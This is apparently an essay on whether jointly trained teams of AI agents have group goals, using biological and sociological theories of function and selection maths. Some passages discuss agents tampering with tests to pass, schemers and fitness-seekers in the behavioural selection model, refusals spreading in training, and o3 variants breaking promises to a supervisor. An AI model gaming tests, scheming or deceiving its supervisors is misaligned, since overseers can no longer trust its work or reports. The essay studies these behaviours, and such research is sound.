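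The reward also affects which patterns self-play can sustain. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to play every member of a small team that had to choose the best of four options (*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*). Each agent saw only part of a table of ratings. A message earned a reward if it reported ratings correctly and so raised the probability its readers would assign to the best option if they reasoned correctly. For comparison, other models trained in the same environment with a reward based only on the team's final result.

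Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven collaboration tasks that were not used in training, each scored out of 100. With the information rewards, the largest model gained a total of 31.85 points across the seven tasks, compared with 11.12 when the reward was for the result alone. The two smaller models gained 24.70 and 27.92 points, compared with 1.74 and 3.06. In one task, the largest model's agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%.

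During training, a fixed program, which included a frozen language model, extracted the ratings from each message. A code that only the agents understood would have earned no information reward, even if it worked well between them. A fixed reader can therefore remove the feedback for such codes in language, much as Hu and colleagues did for colour codes by shuffling the colours.

### Imitating every log

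The simplest way to train a model to imitate recorded episodes is to keep all of them. If a pattern appears in a share $x$ of the episodes, and the model learns to reproduce the frequencies in its data, the pattern's expected share in the next round is also $x$.

The actual share drifts because each round is a finite sample. With $n$ episodes per round, the standard deviation of the share after one round is $\sqrt{x(1-x)/n}$. A pattern that starts at 20%, with 500 episodes per round, typically moves by about 1.8 percentage points in one round and 5.6 over ten. Population geneticists call the same process neutral drift. If the drift went on long enough, the pattern would either disappear or take over, and its chance of taking over would equal its starting share. A pattern that survives this way does so through copying and luck, even if it also helps the team.

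Imitation can increase a majority without any reward, because developers often sample from a model with the randomness turned down, which favours whatever is already common. For example, at a temperature of 0.8 (a setting of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged), a 60 to 40 split between two tokens becomes about 78 to 22 after five rounds of sampling and imitation.

Imitation can also destroy a pattern that every log contains, because it preserves how often agents act in each way but not always how their actions fit together. Suppose half the logs come from teams that used the first tagging code and half from teams that used the second, and that agents within each team understood each other perfectly. A model trained on the mixture will use each code half the time, both when tagging and when reading. Its agents will therefore misunderstand each other in half of their attempts unless something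 in the context reveals which code is in use.

### Keeping only the successes

A filter on outcomes turns imitation into selection. Suppose episodes with the pattern pass the filter 60% of the time and the others 30%. The share in the next round is

$$x' = \frac{0.6\,x}{0.6\,x + 0.3\,(1-x)}.$$

The pattern's odds double every round, so a share of 0.2 becomes 0.33, then 0.5, then 0.67. Only the ratio of the pass rates matters. Rates of 6% and 3% would have the same effect, though the developer would need ten times as many episodes to collect the same amount of data.

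Filtering makes whatever passes the filter more common, whether or not it is good for anyone. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a model trains repeatedly on only the curated part of its own output, its expected reward rises to the maximum and the variance of the reward vanishes. In experiments with image generators, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that ordinary curation led to more and more images of aeroplanes, the most preferred class. When an attacker manipulated the curation, the reward kept falling instead. These results concern single models, but the same mathematics of filtering applies to teams.

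Filtering also quickly locks in arbitrary codes. In the tagging game, only teams whose members use the same code pass, so each round squares the odds of the first code. Its share rises from 55% to 96% in four rounds.

The pattern that retraining sustains depends on the update method as well as the score. In the stag hunt with summed payoffs, a filter that keeps episodes with above-average scores always discards those in which the hunters choose different animals. If the policy starts by choosing stag less than half the time, in most of the kept episodes both hunters choose hare, and hare takes over. A policy that starts by choosing stag 40% of the time would therefore learn to hunt hare under this filter, but would learn to hunt stag under gradient updates on the same shared score, where the threshold was 3/8.

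### Models trained on their own conversations

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a filter of this kind on GPT-3.5. Two copies of the model negotiated over how to divide a few books, hats and balls, which each player valued differently. They exchanged messages, then each submitted a private proposal, and they scored nothing unless the proposals were compatible. In each of up to ten rounds, the copies played 500 games, and the model then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores.

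In the cooperative version, where both players received the sum of their points, the average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1, and the share of games ending in agreement rose from 6.8% to 91.0%. With human partners, agreement rose from 32.7% to 64.0%, so much of what the model had learned was useful outside self-play. Most of the gain came from following the rules and no longer inventing items, rather than from better bargaining. Agreement may have been lower with people than in self-play partly because the model had learned habits that suited only copies of itself, but people also made mistakes, such as not reading its long messages to the end.

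The strictly competitive version shows the filter's effect apart from any benefit to the group. Each player's score was its own points minus the partner's, so the two scores always added up to zero. Too few games gave a positive score to train on, so Liao and colleagues also kept games with a score of zero if the players had agreed. Agreement became more common in self-play because the filter favoured it, even though it could not raise the pair's total. They found no improvement when they tested the trained models against GPT-4.

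In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a group of models with separate weights. Three copies of a model answered a mathematics problem, and three more copies, called critics, revised the answers after reading summaries of what the others had written. The method used a majority vote on the final answers instead of a grader. Each answering model trained on its own first answers that matched the vote, and each critic trained on revisions whose final answer matched the vote.

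Over five rounds on competition problems, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral. A single model trained on the group's answers stopped improving after one round and then got worse, as its answers became more alike. In the group with separate weights, the agents' approaches stayed different or became more different.

The filter rewarded agreement with the majority, so it would have kept a popular mistake as readily as a correct answer. It worked because the majority was right often enough. The filter never rewarded an agent for differing from the others, but differences between agents could persist because each copy imitated its own past answers, much as a code persists once it has a lead. Subramaniam and colleagues found that diversity and accuracy rose together, so the differences may well have helped the group, though that isn't necessarily why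 they persisted.

A training run can combine these routes, for example by using self-play with a shared reward.

| Route | What earns reward or passes the filter | What training retains | Work done by group benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | A higher joint score than comparable rollouts | Behaviour that raises the joint score, given what teammates do | Explains a pattern that beats its alternatives, but updates can settle on a worse one |
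| Self-play | Success with or against copies of the policy | Behaviour that suits the copies, including arbitrary codes | Can explain having a convention, but not which one, and may be absent |
| Reused data, unfiltered | Nothing | Whatever the logs contain, subject to drift | None |
| Reused data, filtered | Passing the filter | Whatever passes more often than its alternatives | Only as far as the filter measures the benefit |

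## The view that selection for a group effect gives the group a goal

Hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive, and those animals had offspring with similar hearts. Many philosophers hold that this history is enough to make pumping the purpose of hearts, even though nobody intended it. The first view of group goals applies the same reasoning to teams shaped by training. If training retained a way of working together because it made the team succeed, then success is the purpose of that way of working, whether or not any agent had it in mind, and the team has success as its goal.

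Philosophers have worked out in detail, mostly for biology, how a history of selection can give something a function. The further claim that something with a function therefore has a goal is much less secure.

### How an effect becomes a function

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing X has the function Z if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Justin Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, points out that his nose helps him breathe and also holds up his glasses, but that only the first is its function. Wright's formula gives the right answer, because helping people breathe is part of the reason they have noses and holding up glasses is not.

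The formula also fits things that have no purpose. Clouds produce rain, the rain fills lakes and rivers, and water that evaporates from them forms new clouds. Clouds are therefore there partly because they produce rain, but producing rain isn't their purpose. Ruth Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, notes that the stages of any cycle would satisfy a definition that asked only for this kind of feedback. She therefore also requires that the trait won out over actual competitors because of its effect, which rules out clouds because rainy clouds never drove out dry ones.

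Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, roughly defines an item as having a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. An item can also have a "derived" function if some device with a function of its own normally performs that function by producing such items. Because an item's function depends on its history, a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping. Millikan accepts that, for the same reason, if scattered molecules happened to come together as an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function.

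A trained habit is not obviously a copy of anything, because an update changes one set of weights without making a second. Garson's definition of function does not require copying. He defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction, or its differential retention, within a population. Differential retention means only that the trait lasted better than its alternatives. In a newborn rat, for example, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre and compete until one connection is left. The surviving connection has no offspring, but it remains because of what it did. Trial-and-error learning also meets the definition. If an animal can run, jump or pull a lever, and only pulling the lever brings food, it learns to pull the lever more often. Garson concludes that the function of pulling the lever is to produce the reward.

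Retention alone is not enough for a function, since hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones and nobody thinks hardness is their function. Garson answers that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, which scattered rocks do not. Rocks in a pile do grind against each other, so he adds a measure of linkage, the share of all possible pairs that interact. Linkage is 0.4 in a pyramid of ten rocks, where 18 of the 45 pairs touch, and close to 1 among connections competing for one muscle fibre. Critics have attacked this appeal to populations, but it remains part of the theory in Garson (2024), *Functions and Populations*.

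### Functions in human groups

Sociologists largely stopped talking about functions after critics such as Elster attacked the practice. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, want to restore it. They think a sociologist may say that a social pattern is there because of what it does, if she can identify the process that selected it. Organisations may copy the pattern from one another, or people may reinforce it, for instance by giving status to those whose behaviour pleases them. Max Weber's account of bureaucracy has this form, since he thought it spread because it was technically superior to other ways of organising.

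Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa keep Elster's demand for a real mechanism, but they call it an "enormous mistake" to limit functional explanations to effects that nobody intends or recognises. People often know what their institutions do for them. If that is right, checking can still have a functional explanation even when an agent writes in its reasoning that a check would help the team.

On this view, selection can explain why a pattern spread at the expense of its alternatives, but not why it first appeared. A pattern that spread by luck has no function on this view.

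### Applying the account to the checking team

The trait is the policy's tendency to review a teammate's work and to act on reviews. Its competitors are the other actions the policy might take at the same point, such as writing more code or stopping early. They strictly compete because the probabilities of all possible next actions in any one context add up to one, so reporting a fault can become more probable only if another action becomes less probable. By Garson's measure of linkage, these tendencies would belong with the nerve connections rather than with the rocks.

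In the repair example, teams that checked scored higher because they checked, and the updates made checking more common for that reason. So one function of checking is to raise the score. Millikan says that most traits have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, and checking does too. The checker's report prompts a repair, the repair makes a test pass, and the passed test raises the score.

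Whether checking gains a new function depends on how the habit arose. If a model is trained to imitate every log, good or bad, checking gains none, because the habit persists whether or not it helped the team. Garson says something similar about Hebb's rule, by which a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger merely because one often activates the other. He thinks this may amplify existing functions but cannot create new ones.

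*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, but records the objection that the variation in gradient descent is biased. Natural selection works on mutations that arise blindly, whereas the gradient points towards improvement, so one might doubt that a weight update is selection at all. The objection has less force against reinforcement learning than against the earlier stage at which a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning the policy produces rival attempts before the grader scores them, so checking has actual competitors of the kind Millikan asks for. The model tries no rival answers in text prediction before the gradient determines which way to move the weights.

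The accounts differ on what happens when training stops. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa hold that a trait loses its function once the selection process disappears, though the trait may survive by inertia, like the human appendix. If functions gave groups their goals, a team would then lose its goal when the developer froze its weights, even though it went on behaving exactly as before. Defenders of the view do better to follow Millikan, who holds that a trait keeps its old function. But they must then accept a version of her double, in which the teams of a second model that happened to have the same weights without the same history would have no goal, even though the model would behave identically on every task.

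All of this assumes that training selected a feature of the team, an assumption that the second view of group goals rejects.

### From a function to a goal

Hearts have functions but don't try to do anything. Defenders of the view can still appeal to Millikan, who offers her definition as a theory of what purpose is, much as "H2O" is a theory of what water is. On her account, feedback and the flexible pursuit of a target are only signs of purpose, as turning litmus paper red is only a sign of acidity. By this reasoning, someone who requires flexible behaviour before granting that a team has a purpose is confusing the evidence for purpose with purpose itself.

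This is a good defence of purposes, but Millikan grants those to can openers as well. The goal claim is that the team pursues success, and a can opener pursues nothing. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa distinguish having a function from pursuing a goal. They call behaviour goal-directed if it corrects its errors and can reach the same end by different routes, regardless of why the thing behaving that way exists. In their view, individual capitalists have goals but capitalism does not. So even though they defend functions in social life, they do not infer a group's goals from its functions. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, a qualified defence of functional methods, is similarly wary of purposes that nobody can trace to human agents, because such purposes seem to imply that institutions have thoughts of their own.

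The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers behaviour from the structuring causes, which set the system up to respond that way. In his example, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a mouse triggers the movement of a cursor, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. Learning can be a structuring cause too. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Some state in its brain already occurs when the light is on, and conditioning connects that state to pressing the bar because it occurs then. Dretske would say that learning has recruited the state, which now has the function of indicating the light. It has become a representation, which can be wrong and which guides what the rat does.

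Something like this could happen in the checker. Suppose a pattern of activity in its network tends to occur when it reads faulty code, but at first has no particular connection with sending a report. If training connects the two because reports sent in that state led to repairs, the pattern comes to represent a fault on Dretske's account. But this representation is inside one agent's processing, and it is more like a belief than a goal because it represents how the code is.

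For a group to have a goal, some state of the group would have to represent a result and steer the members towards it. Such a state is most likely to be in something the agents share. For example, a team might keep a list of failing tests on its message board, and its members might choose their next job from the list and stop work when it is empty. If training strengthened these habits because the list tracked what remained to be done, the list would have the function of showing how far the team was from passing every test. This is closer to a goal than checking is, because the list directs several agents' work towards one outcome.

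It is unclear whether Dretske's account can support this view. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to build representation out of correlation and function fails, though in ways that point to a better theory. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general objection to teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what inner states represent by what selection retained them for. It argues that these theories assign content to states in a system that already uses such states to guide its behaviour, so they cannot explain how the system came to use content. The same problem arises for the team. Teleosemantics may explain what the list of failing tests represents, but it assumes that the list has a user, so it cannot establish that the team uses the list, over and above the agents who each read it.

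Philosophers have applied teleosemantics to trained networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection and suggests that the finished weights encode the functions for which training selected the model. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also uses training, including reinforcement learning from human ratings, to determine what counts as success in a model's behaviour. Both are about what single models represent. Nobody seems to have combined this literature with the sociological one to argue that a jointly trained group has a goal because training selected for a group effect. The view is therefore pieced together from the work of writers who might not endorse the whole.

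### Habits that came along with success

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. His example was a toy in which balls fall through holes and only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls are all green, so there is selection of green balls, but selection only for small size.

Training on successful episodes is prone to the same ambiguity. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote anthropologists who ask whether people succeed because of how they farm, how they cook or how they sacrifice to the spirits. Neighbours who cannot tell will copy all three, so useless customs spread with useful ones. Similarly, in the training experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, refusals spread along with correct answers because there was selection of the refusals but not for them.

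Defenders of the view reply that their theory already requires selection for the effect, so a habit has a function only if it was selected for what it does, not if it merely accompanied something else that was selected. This protects the theory but makes it hard to apply. The growth of peer review in *Avalon-M1* suggests at most that reviewing was selected. To learn whether it was selected for catching faults, someone would have to compare otherwise similar teams with and without reviews while the habit was spreading.

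### A high grade or a good result

Even if the checks did spread because of their effects, it is still unclear which effect to call the goal. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection to theories of this kind. If all the flies in an animal's world are small, dark, flying things, and nothing else there is, then the history of selection is the same whether the animal was selected for catching flies or for catching small, dark, flying things.

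In a training run, the two candidates are working code and passed tests, and a team sometimes achieves the second without the first. Suppose that, of eight teams, two repair the library, two tamper with the tests so that they always pass, and four fail. If the first four teams score 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.5, and repairing and tampering both get an advantage of +0.5, so the update promotes them equally. Both earn the same grade, which is the only result of the team's work that enters the update. Garson's remark that the function of pulling the lever is to produce the reward seems to apply here unchanged.

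A defender can reply that working code may be a function too. If no team found a way to cheat, then teams passed the tests by writing working code, and working code was one of the effects that led from the check to the reward. That seems right, but it makes working code a means to the grade. If there had been another way to get the grade, training would have supported that too. Human organisations likewise often adopt procedures that look legitimate to funders and partners, whether or not the procedures are efficient, as Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note. So if selection determines a team's goal, the goal is most likely a high grade, which is not what people usually mean when they say that a team of agents is trying to repair a library.

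Some philosophers would go further and deny that a grade is the right kind of effect. McLaughlin (2000), in *Feedback Mechanisms and Their Beneficiaries*, discusses the condition that a trait has a function only if it serves a system that has a good of its own. A team that disbands at the end of the episode gains nothing from its score, so checking would have no function under this condition. Many supporters of the historical approach reject the condition, because a benefit that played no part in selection could be a coincidence. They can still say that checking has a function, but not that this function shows checking is good for the team.

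### The developer's choice of reward

The developer wrote the grader, so perhaps the only purposes in a training run are the developer's. One could say the same of breeding. The flattened face of a bulldog does nothing to help the bulldog survive. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that its proper function is to please people, but that purpose was the breeder's, not the dog's.

The obvious reply is that what gets selected often differs from what anyone intended. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa argue that a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient to give something a function. They mention the Young Men's Christian Association, which began with a religious mission and moved towards exercise and "character development" as it opened its membership to all ages and religions. Tampering with tests is a clearer example. No developer wants it, but if it spread because it earned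 reward, then earning reward is its function.

Millikan's derived functions give the developer a larger role, because a device made for a purpose can pass that purpose on to what it produces. People build training programs to get useful software, so tampering would do what the updates selected it for but fail to serve the training program's purpose. Garson thinks that derived functions are an unnecessary complication for brain structures that arise through selection within a lifetime. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* addresses Garson's charge that, without derived functions, Millikan's theory cannot account for behaviour that animals learn through reward. If derived functions count, checking has the function of serving the developer's purpose as well as earning the grade.

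Neither answer settles whose goal it is. A purpose that began with a breeder can become the animal's own. Shepherds bred and trained sheepdogs for the shepherds' benefit, yet a sheepdog that runs round a wall to head off a stray is itself trying to gather the flock. Likewise, the developer's choice of reward doesn't prevent a team from having a goal. But selection alone doesn't show that the team has one, since people selected both the bulldog's face and the sheepdog's herding, and only the herding is the pursuit of a goal. We can tell them apart by looking at what the sheepdog does when a sheep breaks away, which the history of its breeding doesn't include.

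## The view that training selects policies and not groups

The second view of group goals starts from the fact that a repair team has only the weights that all its agents share, whereas a sheepdog has its own brain, shaped by breeding and training. It holds that training selects policies, and that a collective pattern is a by-product of policies that each do well. On this view, "the team's goal" is shorthand for what the policy does in several contexts at once.

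### Fleet herds and fleet deer

The best-known version of this kind of argument comes from the biologist George C. Williams, who contrasted a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). In a herd of fleet deer, each deer is fast because speed kept its own ancestors alive. The herd is fast only because its members are, even if its speed means that it loses fewer of them to wolves. It would be a fleet herd only if selection had retained some feature of herds because it made herds fast.

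Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, disagree with Williams about group selection but defend his reasoning about adaptation. Under what they call Williams' Principle, adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. For example, worms improve the soil by digesting it, but their guts evolved because digestion feeds the worms. Any good it does the surrounding ecosystem is a "fortuitous benefit".

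A team of agents could get a fortuitous benefit in the same way. In *Avalon-M1*, when an agent's context grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary of at most 12,000 tokens. Suppose a developer used such a limit and rewarded each agent only for its own work. Agents that kept clear notes in shared files could resume their work more easily. Their teammates could also read the notes and would stop duplicating work. The team would gain a division of labour, but training would have retained the note-taking because it helped the agent that took the notes.

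Results from *Avalon-M1* bear on how much of a trained team's success is like the speed of a fleet herd. Zarov and colleagues compared their model working alone with the same model running a team of up to eight specialists. The team did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model by another method, did worse as a team than alone on 12 of the 16. So Avalon's training seems to have taught it something about working in teams that Nemotron lacks.

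When a single Avalon agent could write as many tokens as the whole team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. Jha and colleagues add that Avalon's agents can read each other's full records, so the gain could come from one agent that in effect sees everything. They also point out that Zarov and colleagues did not train a single-agent model on the same tasks for comparison. A good part of what looks like the group's improvement may therefore be improvement in the individual agents.

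### What individualism rules out

Elster accepts methodological individualism, the doctrine that social scientists should explain social phenomena by what individuals do, want and believe. This gives him a second objection to functional explanation, besides the missing feedback loop. If an institution exists for the sake of capitalism and no person intended that, the purpose seems to belong to capitalism itself, and Elster does not believe in collective subjects of that kind.

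Critics reply that this objection needs an implausibly strong individualism, on which only individuals really exist. A weaker individualism requires only that the explanation work through the actions of individuals. Competition between firms, the social case of selection that Elster accepted, meets this requirement. Clerks, managers and customers do everything that happens in it, yet it explains why a practice is common by what the practice does for firms, without assuming that any firm has a mind. So an individualist of the weaker kind can accept that checking has a function for the team and still deny that the team has a goal.

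The formula for the weight update meets the weaker demand, because every term in it concerns one action by one agent in one context. The individuals are harder to identify. Each agent lasts for only one episode, so someone who says that training selects individuals must mean the policy that the agents share. Elster wanted explanations in terms of persons because persons have desires and beliefs that make sense of their actions. An individualist about training can't assume that a policy also has desires and beliefs.

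### Selection between teams and within them

Biologists have a standard way to separate selection between groups from selection within them. It is an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s, and Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, explains it and its rival. Let $z$ be 1 for an agent that helps its teammates and 0 for one that does not, and let $w$ be the agent's payoff. $Z$ and $W$ are the averages of $z$ and $w$ in a team, and $\bar{w}$ is the average payoff of all agents. If each agent's behaviour recurs in the next round in proportion to its payoff, the share of helpers changes by

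$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{1}{\bar{w}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}(W, Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{team}}(w, z)\big]\Big].$$

The first covariance is large when teams with more helpers earn more than other teams. We calculate the second within each team and then average it over teams. It is positive if helpers earn more than their teammates and negative if they earn less.

For example, one team of four agents has three helpers and another team of four has one. Every agent starts with a payoff of 10. Each helper gives up 2 and adds 2 to the payoff of each of its three teammates.

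In the first team, each helper gives up 2 and receives 4 from the other two helpers, so it ends with 12. The fourth agent gives up nothing and receives 6, so it ends with 16. The team's average is 13. In the second team, the helper ends with 8 and the others with 12 each, for an average of 11. The average over both teams is 12.

The teams' shares of helpers, 0.75 and 0.25, each differ from the overall share of 0.5 by 0.25, and their average payoffs each differ from the overall average by 1. The team with more helpers earns more, so the between-team term is 0.25 × 1 = +0.25. Inside each team, helpers earn 4 less than the others. The covariance within each team is this difference times the share of helpers times the share of non-helpers, or −4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = −0.75 in both teams. The two terms add up to −0.5. Dividing by the average payoff of 12 gives a change of about −0.042, so the share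 of helpers falls from 50% to 45.8% even though the team with more helpers earns more.

Now suppose the developer gives every member its team's average payoff instead of its own. Helpers and non-helpers in the same team then earn the same, so the within-team term is zero. The between-team term is still +0.25, and the share of helpers rises to 52.1%.

The single advantage in *Avalon-M1* has the same effect. A reward there follows a particular agent's use of a tool, so some agents collect more than others, but the update doesn't depend on which agent collected it. Some differences within a team remain, because the update skips an agent's tokens if that agent gets stuck repeating itself.

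### Whether the shared score makes the team the unit

Sober and Wilson would say the second calculation describes group selection. They discuss a trait that makes groups fitter but leaves its bearers exactly as fit as other members of the same group. Biologists who disagree about how to measure group selection agree that in this case there is selection between groups and none between individuals. If helping took over in this way, Sober and Wilson would call it a group adaptation.

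An individualist can answer that the between-team term can be positive even when the team has no effect on how its members fare. If a zebra's survival depends only on its own speed, herds with more fast zebras still do better on average, so the between-herd term is positive. Okasha points out that the equation would work even if an investigator had drawn the group boundaries arbitrarily.

Careful coding could be analogous to running speed. Suppose a careful coder earns 4 more for itself and adds nothing to its teammates' payoffs, and that, as before, one team has three careful coders and the other has one. The average payoffs are again 13 and 11, so the between-team term is again +0.25.

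Okasha prefers contextual analysis, which distinguishes the two traits. It estimates how an agent's payoff depends on its own trait ($z$) and, separately, on its team's average ($Z$). For careful coding with individual rewards, the payoff is $10 + 4z$, so the team makes no difference. For helping, the payoff is $10 - 4z + 8Z$. The coefficient of $z$ is −4 because, if the team's share of helpers stays fixed, an agent that helps loses 2 by helping and also has one fewer helper among its teammates. Multiplying each coefficient by the variance of its variable splits the total change into an individual effect and a team effect.

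| Trait and reward | Between teams | Within teams | Team effect | Individual effect | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping, own payoff | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.50 | −1.00 | 45.8% |
| Helping, team average | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 52.1% |
| Careful coding, own payoff | +0.25 | +0.75 | 0 | +1.00 | 58.3% |
| Careful coding, team average | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 52.1% |

The middle four columns show changes before division by the average payoff of 12. The between-team column is the same in every row, so it can't show whether a trait involves the team. Contextual analysis separates helping from careful coding when agents earn their own payoffs. But when each agent receives the team average, its payoff is $10 + 4Z$ for either trait, and neither method can distinguish a trait that works through teammates from one that each agent exercises alone.

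Sober and Wilson handle the zebra case by defining groups one trait at a time. A herd is not a group with respect to running speed, because no zebra's fitness depends on how fast the others run. This definition works for zebras, but when agents share a score, each agent's payoff depends on everything its teammates do that affects the score. The team is then a group with respect to careful coding as much as helping.

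So the shared score does make the team the unit whose success counts in the update, but it doesn't follow that training retains collective patterns in particular. If a developer rewards a herd of deer for its speed, training may just make each deer faster, and will do so whenever that is the easiest way to make the herd faster. To show that a trained habit is collective, someone has to look at how it raises the score, for example by checking whether reporting faults still helps when no teammate acts on the reports.

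### Agents that run on the same weights

Parameter sharing strengthens the individualist's argument. If every member runs on the same weights, the members are like genetically identical organisms, and none of them can pass on its weights at a teammate's expense. Whatever raises the team's score also earns more reward for the policy. Selection on the team is then the same as selection on the policy, and describing what happened to the policy seems to be enough. The comparison of Avalon's weights to a gene pool fits this reading, since a gene pool has no aims of its own.

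Evolutionary biologists have had the same argument about groups of clones. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen hold that natural selection leads organisms to maximise their inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. Sober and Wilson report that Gardner and Grafen therefore conclude that the individual is always a "unit of adaptation", however strong group selection was, while the group is one only in special circumstances. The mathematics doesn't favour either side. Lehtonen explains in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* that Price's work underlies theories of selection among both relatives and groups.

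Both sides agree that helping which evolves in clonal groups is a group adaptation. Sober and Wilson object to also calling it an individual adaptation, because the members of a clonal group are alike, so none can do better than another and no individual selection takes place. Helping spreads only because groups of helpers outdo groups without helpers. A definition that still counted helping as an individual adaptation would count every adaptation as one, so the word "individual" would distinguish nothing.

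The same objection applies to the claim that training selects policies. The claim is true of every row in the table, so it can't explain why helping falls to 45.8% under one reward and rises to 52.1% under the other. The results differ because the second reward removes competition within the team but keeps competition between teams. Even an account that describes only the policy has to refer to the team to explain what the policy was rewarded for.

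Gardner and Grafen also argue that policing, in which members punish those who cheat, can't be a group adaptation, because a group becomes a "superorganism" only once policing is in place. One could similarly argue that a writer and a checker are not a team until they review each other's work. Sober and Wilson reply that groups can compete before they are well integrated, and that this competition can produce a superorganism. This seems right for the repair team, since pairs of agents earned joint scores and the update compared those scores before most pairs had begun to check.

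The comparison with clones is also inexact. In a clonal colony of aphids, a new gene is present in every member, so selection acts on differences between colonies. In a training run, the differences come from random sampling, so one agent may help while a teammate with identical weights does not.

If a single policy played all eight agents in the example and helped at random half the time, the expected variance between teams in the share of helpers would be 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625, the same as in the example. If the developer then weighted each agent's actions by that agent's own payoff, helping would decline, even though every agent it benefited ran on the same weights. The update would include the payoff of 2 that the helper gave up but not what the teammates gained.

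The claim that selection on the team and on the policy coincide is true of *Avalon-M1* because its developers gave the agents both identical weights and a shared reward. Identical weights alone would not have been enough, even though identical genes are enough for selection to favour helping in a clonal colony.

All of this concerns functions, not goals. Sober and Wilson warn against taking biologists literally when they describe organisms as "trying" to maximise their fitness, and the same caution applies to teams.

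### What reward shapes and what a policy aims at

A further argument, which applies to single agents as well as teams, is that even a policy selected for earning reward need not aim at reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, credit the AI researcher Alex Turner with the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or representing it internally.

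The reward only scales an update made after the agent has acted. A high score can strengthen the checker's tendency to report faults even if the checker never thinks about the score, before or after the update. Similarly, evolution selected people's ancestors for leaving descendants, but people mostly want food, company and sleep.

The argument is strongest for the kind of training described so far, where reward acts only through updates. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some algorithms, for example, predict the reward of each action and choose the action with the highest prediction, so reward affects the choice directly. Language models add another complication because they are trained on text about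 graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Some of their early reasoning may therefore already concern the grader, and updates can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to high scores.

Pettit noticed a similar gap in the explanation of human behaviour. Economists explain much of what people do by self-interest, yet people mostly deliberate about friendship, fairness and promises. He answers, as he does for functional explanation, that self-interest may explain why a pattern is robust without producing the behaviour on each occasion. Reward could likewise explain why checking is robust, even though the checker's own reasoning was about faulty code.

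Even if reward does not fix a policy's aim, we can still ask which aims it makes more likely. The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed, addresses this question. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes the method. The first step is to draw a graph of the possible consequences of a model's actions, including the consequence that whatever drove the action keeps its influence after training. The second is to ask which "cognitive patterns" would act during training in ways that best secure that influence.

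The post gives three prominent answers. A fitness-seeker wants reward or the influence itself. A schemer seeks influence as a means to some other long-term aim. A kludge has several narrower aims, such as passing the tests and pleasing the user, that happen to earn reward on the training tasks. All three behave identically in training when they perform at their best, so the reward cannot distinguish between them, but they may behave very differently afterwards.

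In the repair team, a checker would report the fault whether it wanted a high grade, wanted to be deployed, disliked broken code, or cared about the team's success. If checkers with these different motives acted identically, an update on the shared score would not favour the one that cared about the team. A shared reward therefore doesn't ensure that each agent has a cooperative motive, let alone that the team has a goal beyond its members' motives.

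*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives, which could be the main influence on them. It also predicts that motives will keep changing after deployment as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other. This is a problem for an account based on selection in training, because if agents acquire aims from one another, the group will partly explain what each one wants, even though training only updated a policy.

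Højmark and colleagues tried to measure one motive directly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities training run with no safety training and fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others on documents implying the reverse. The copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

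A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, also rose during the run, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

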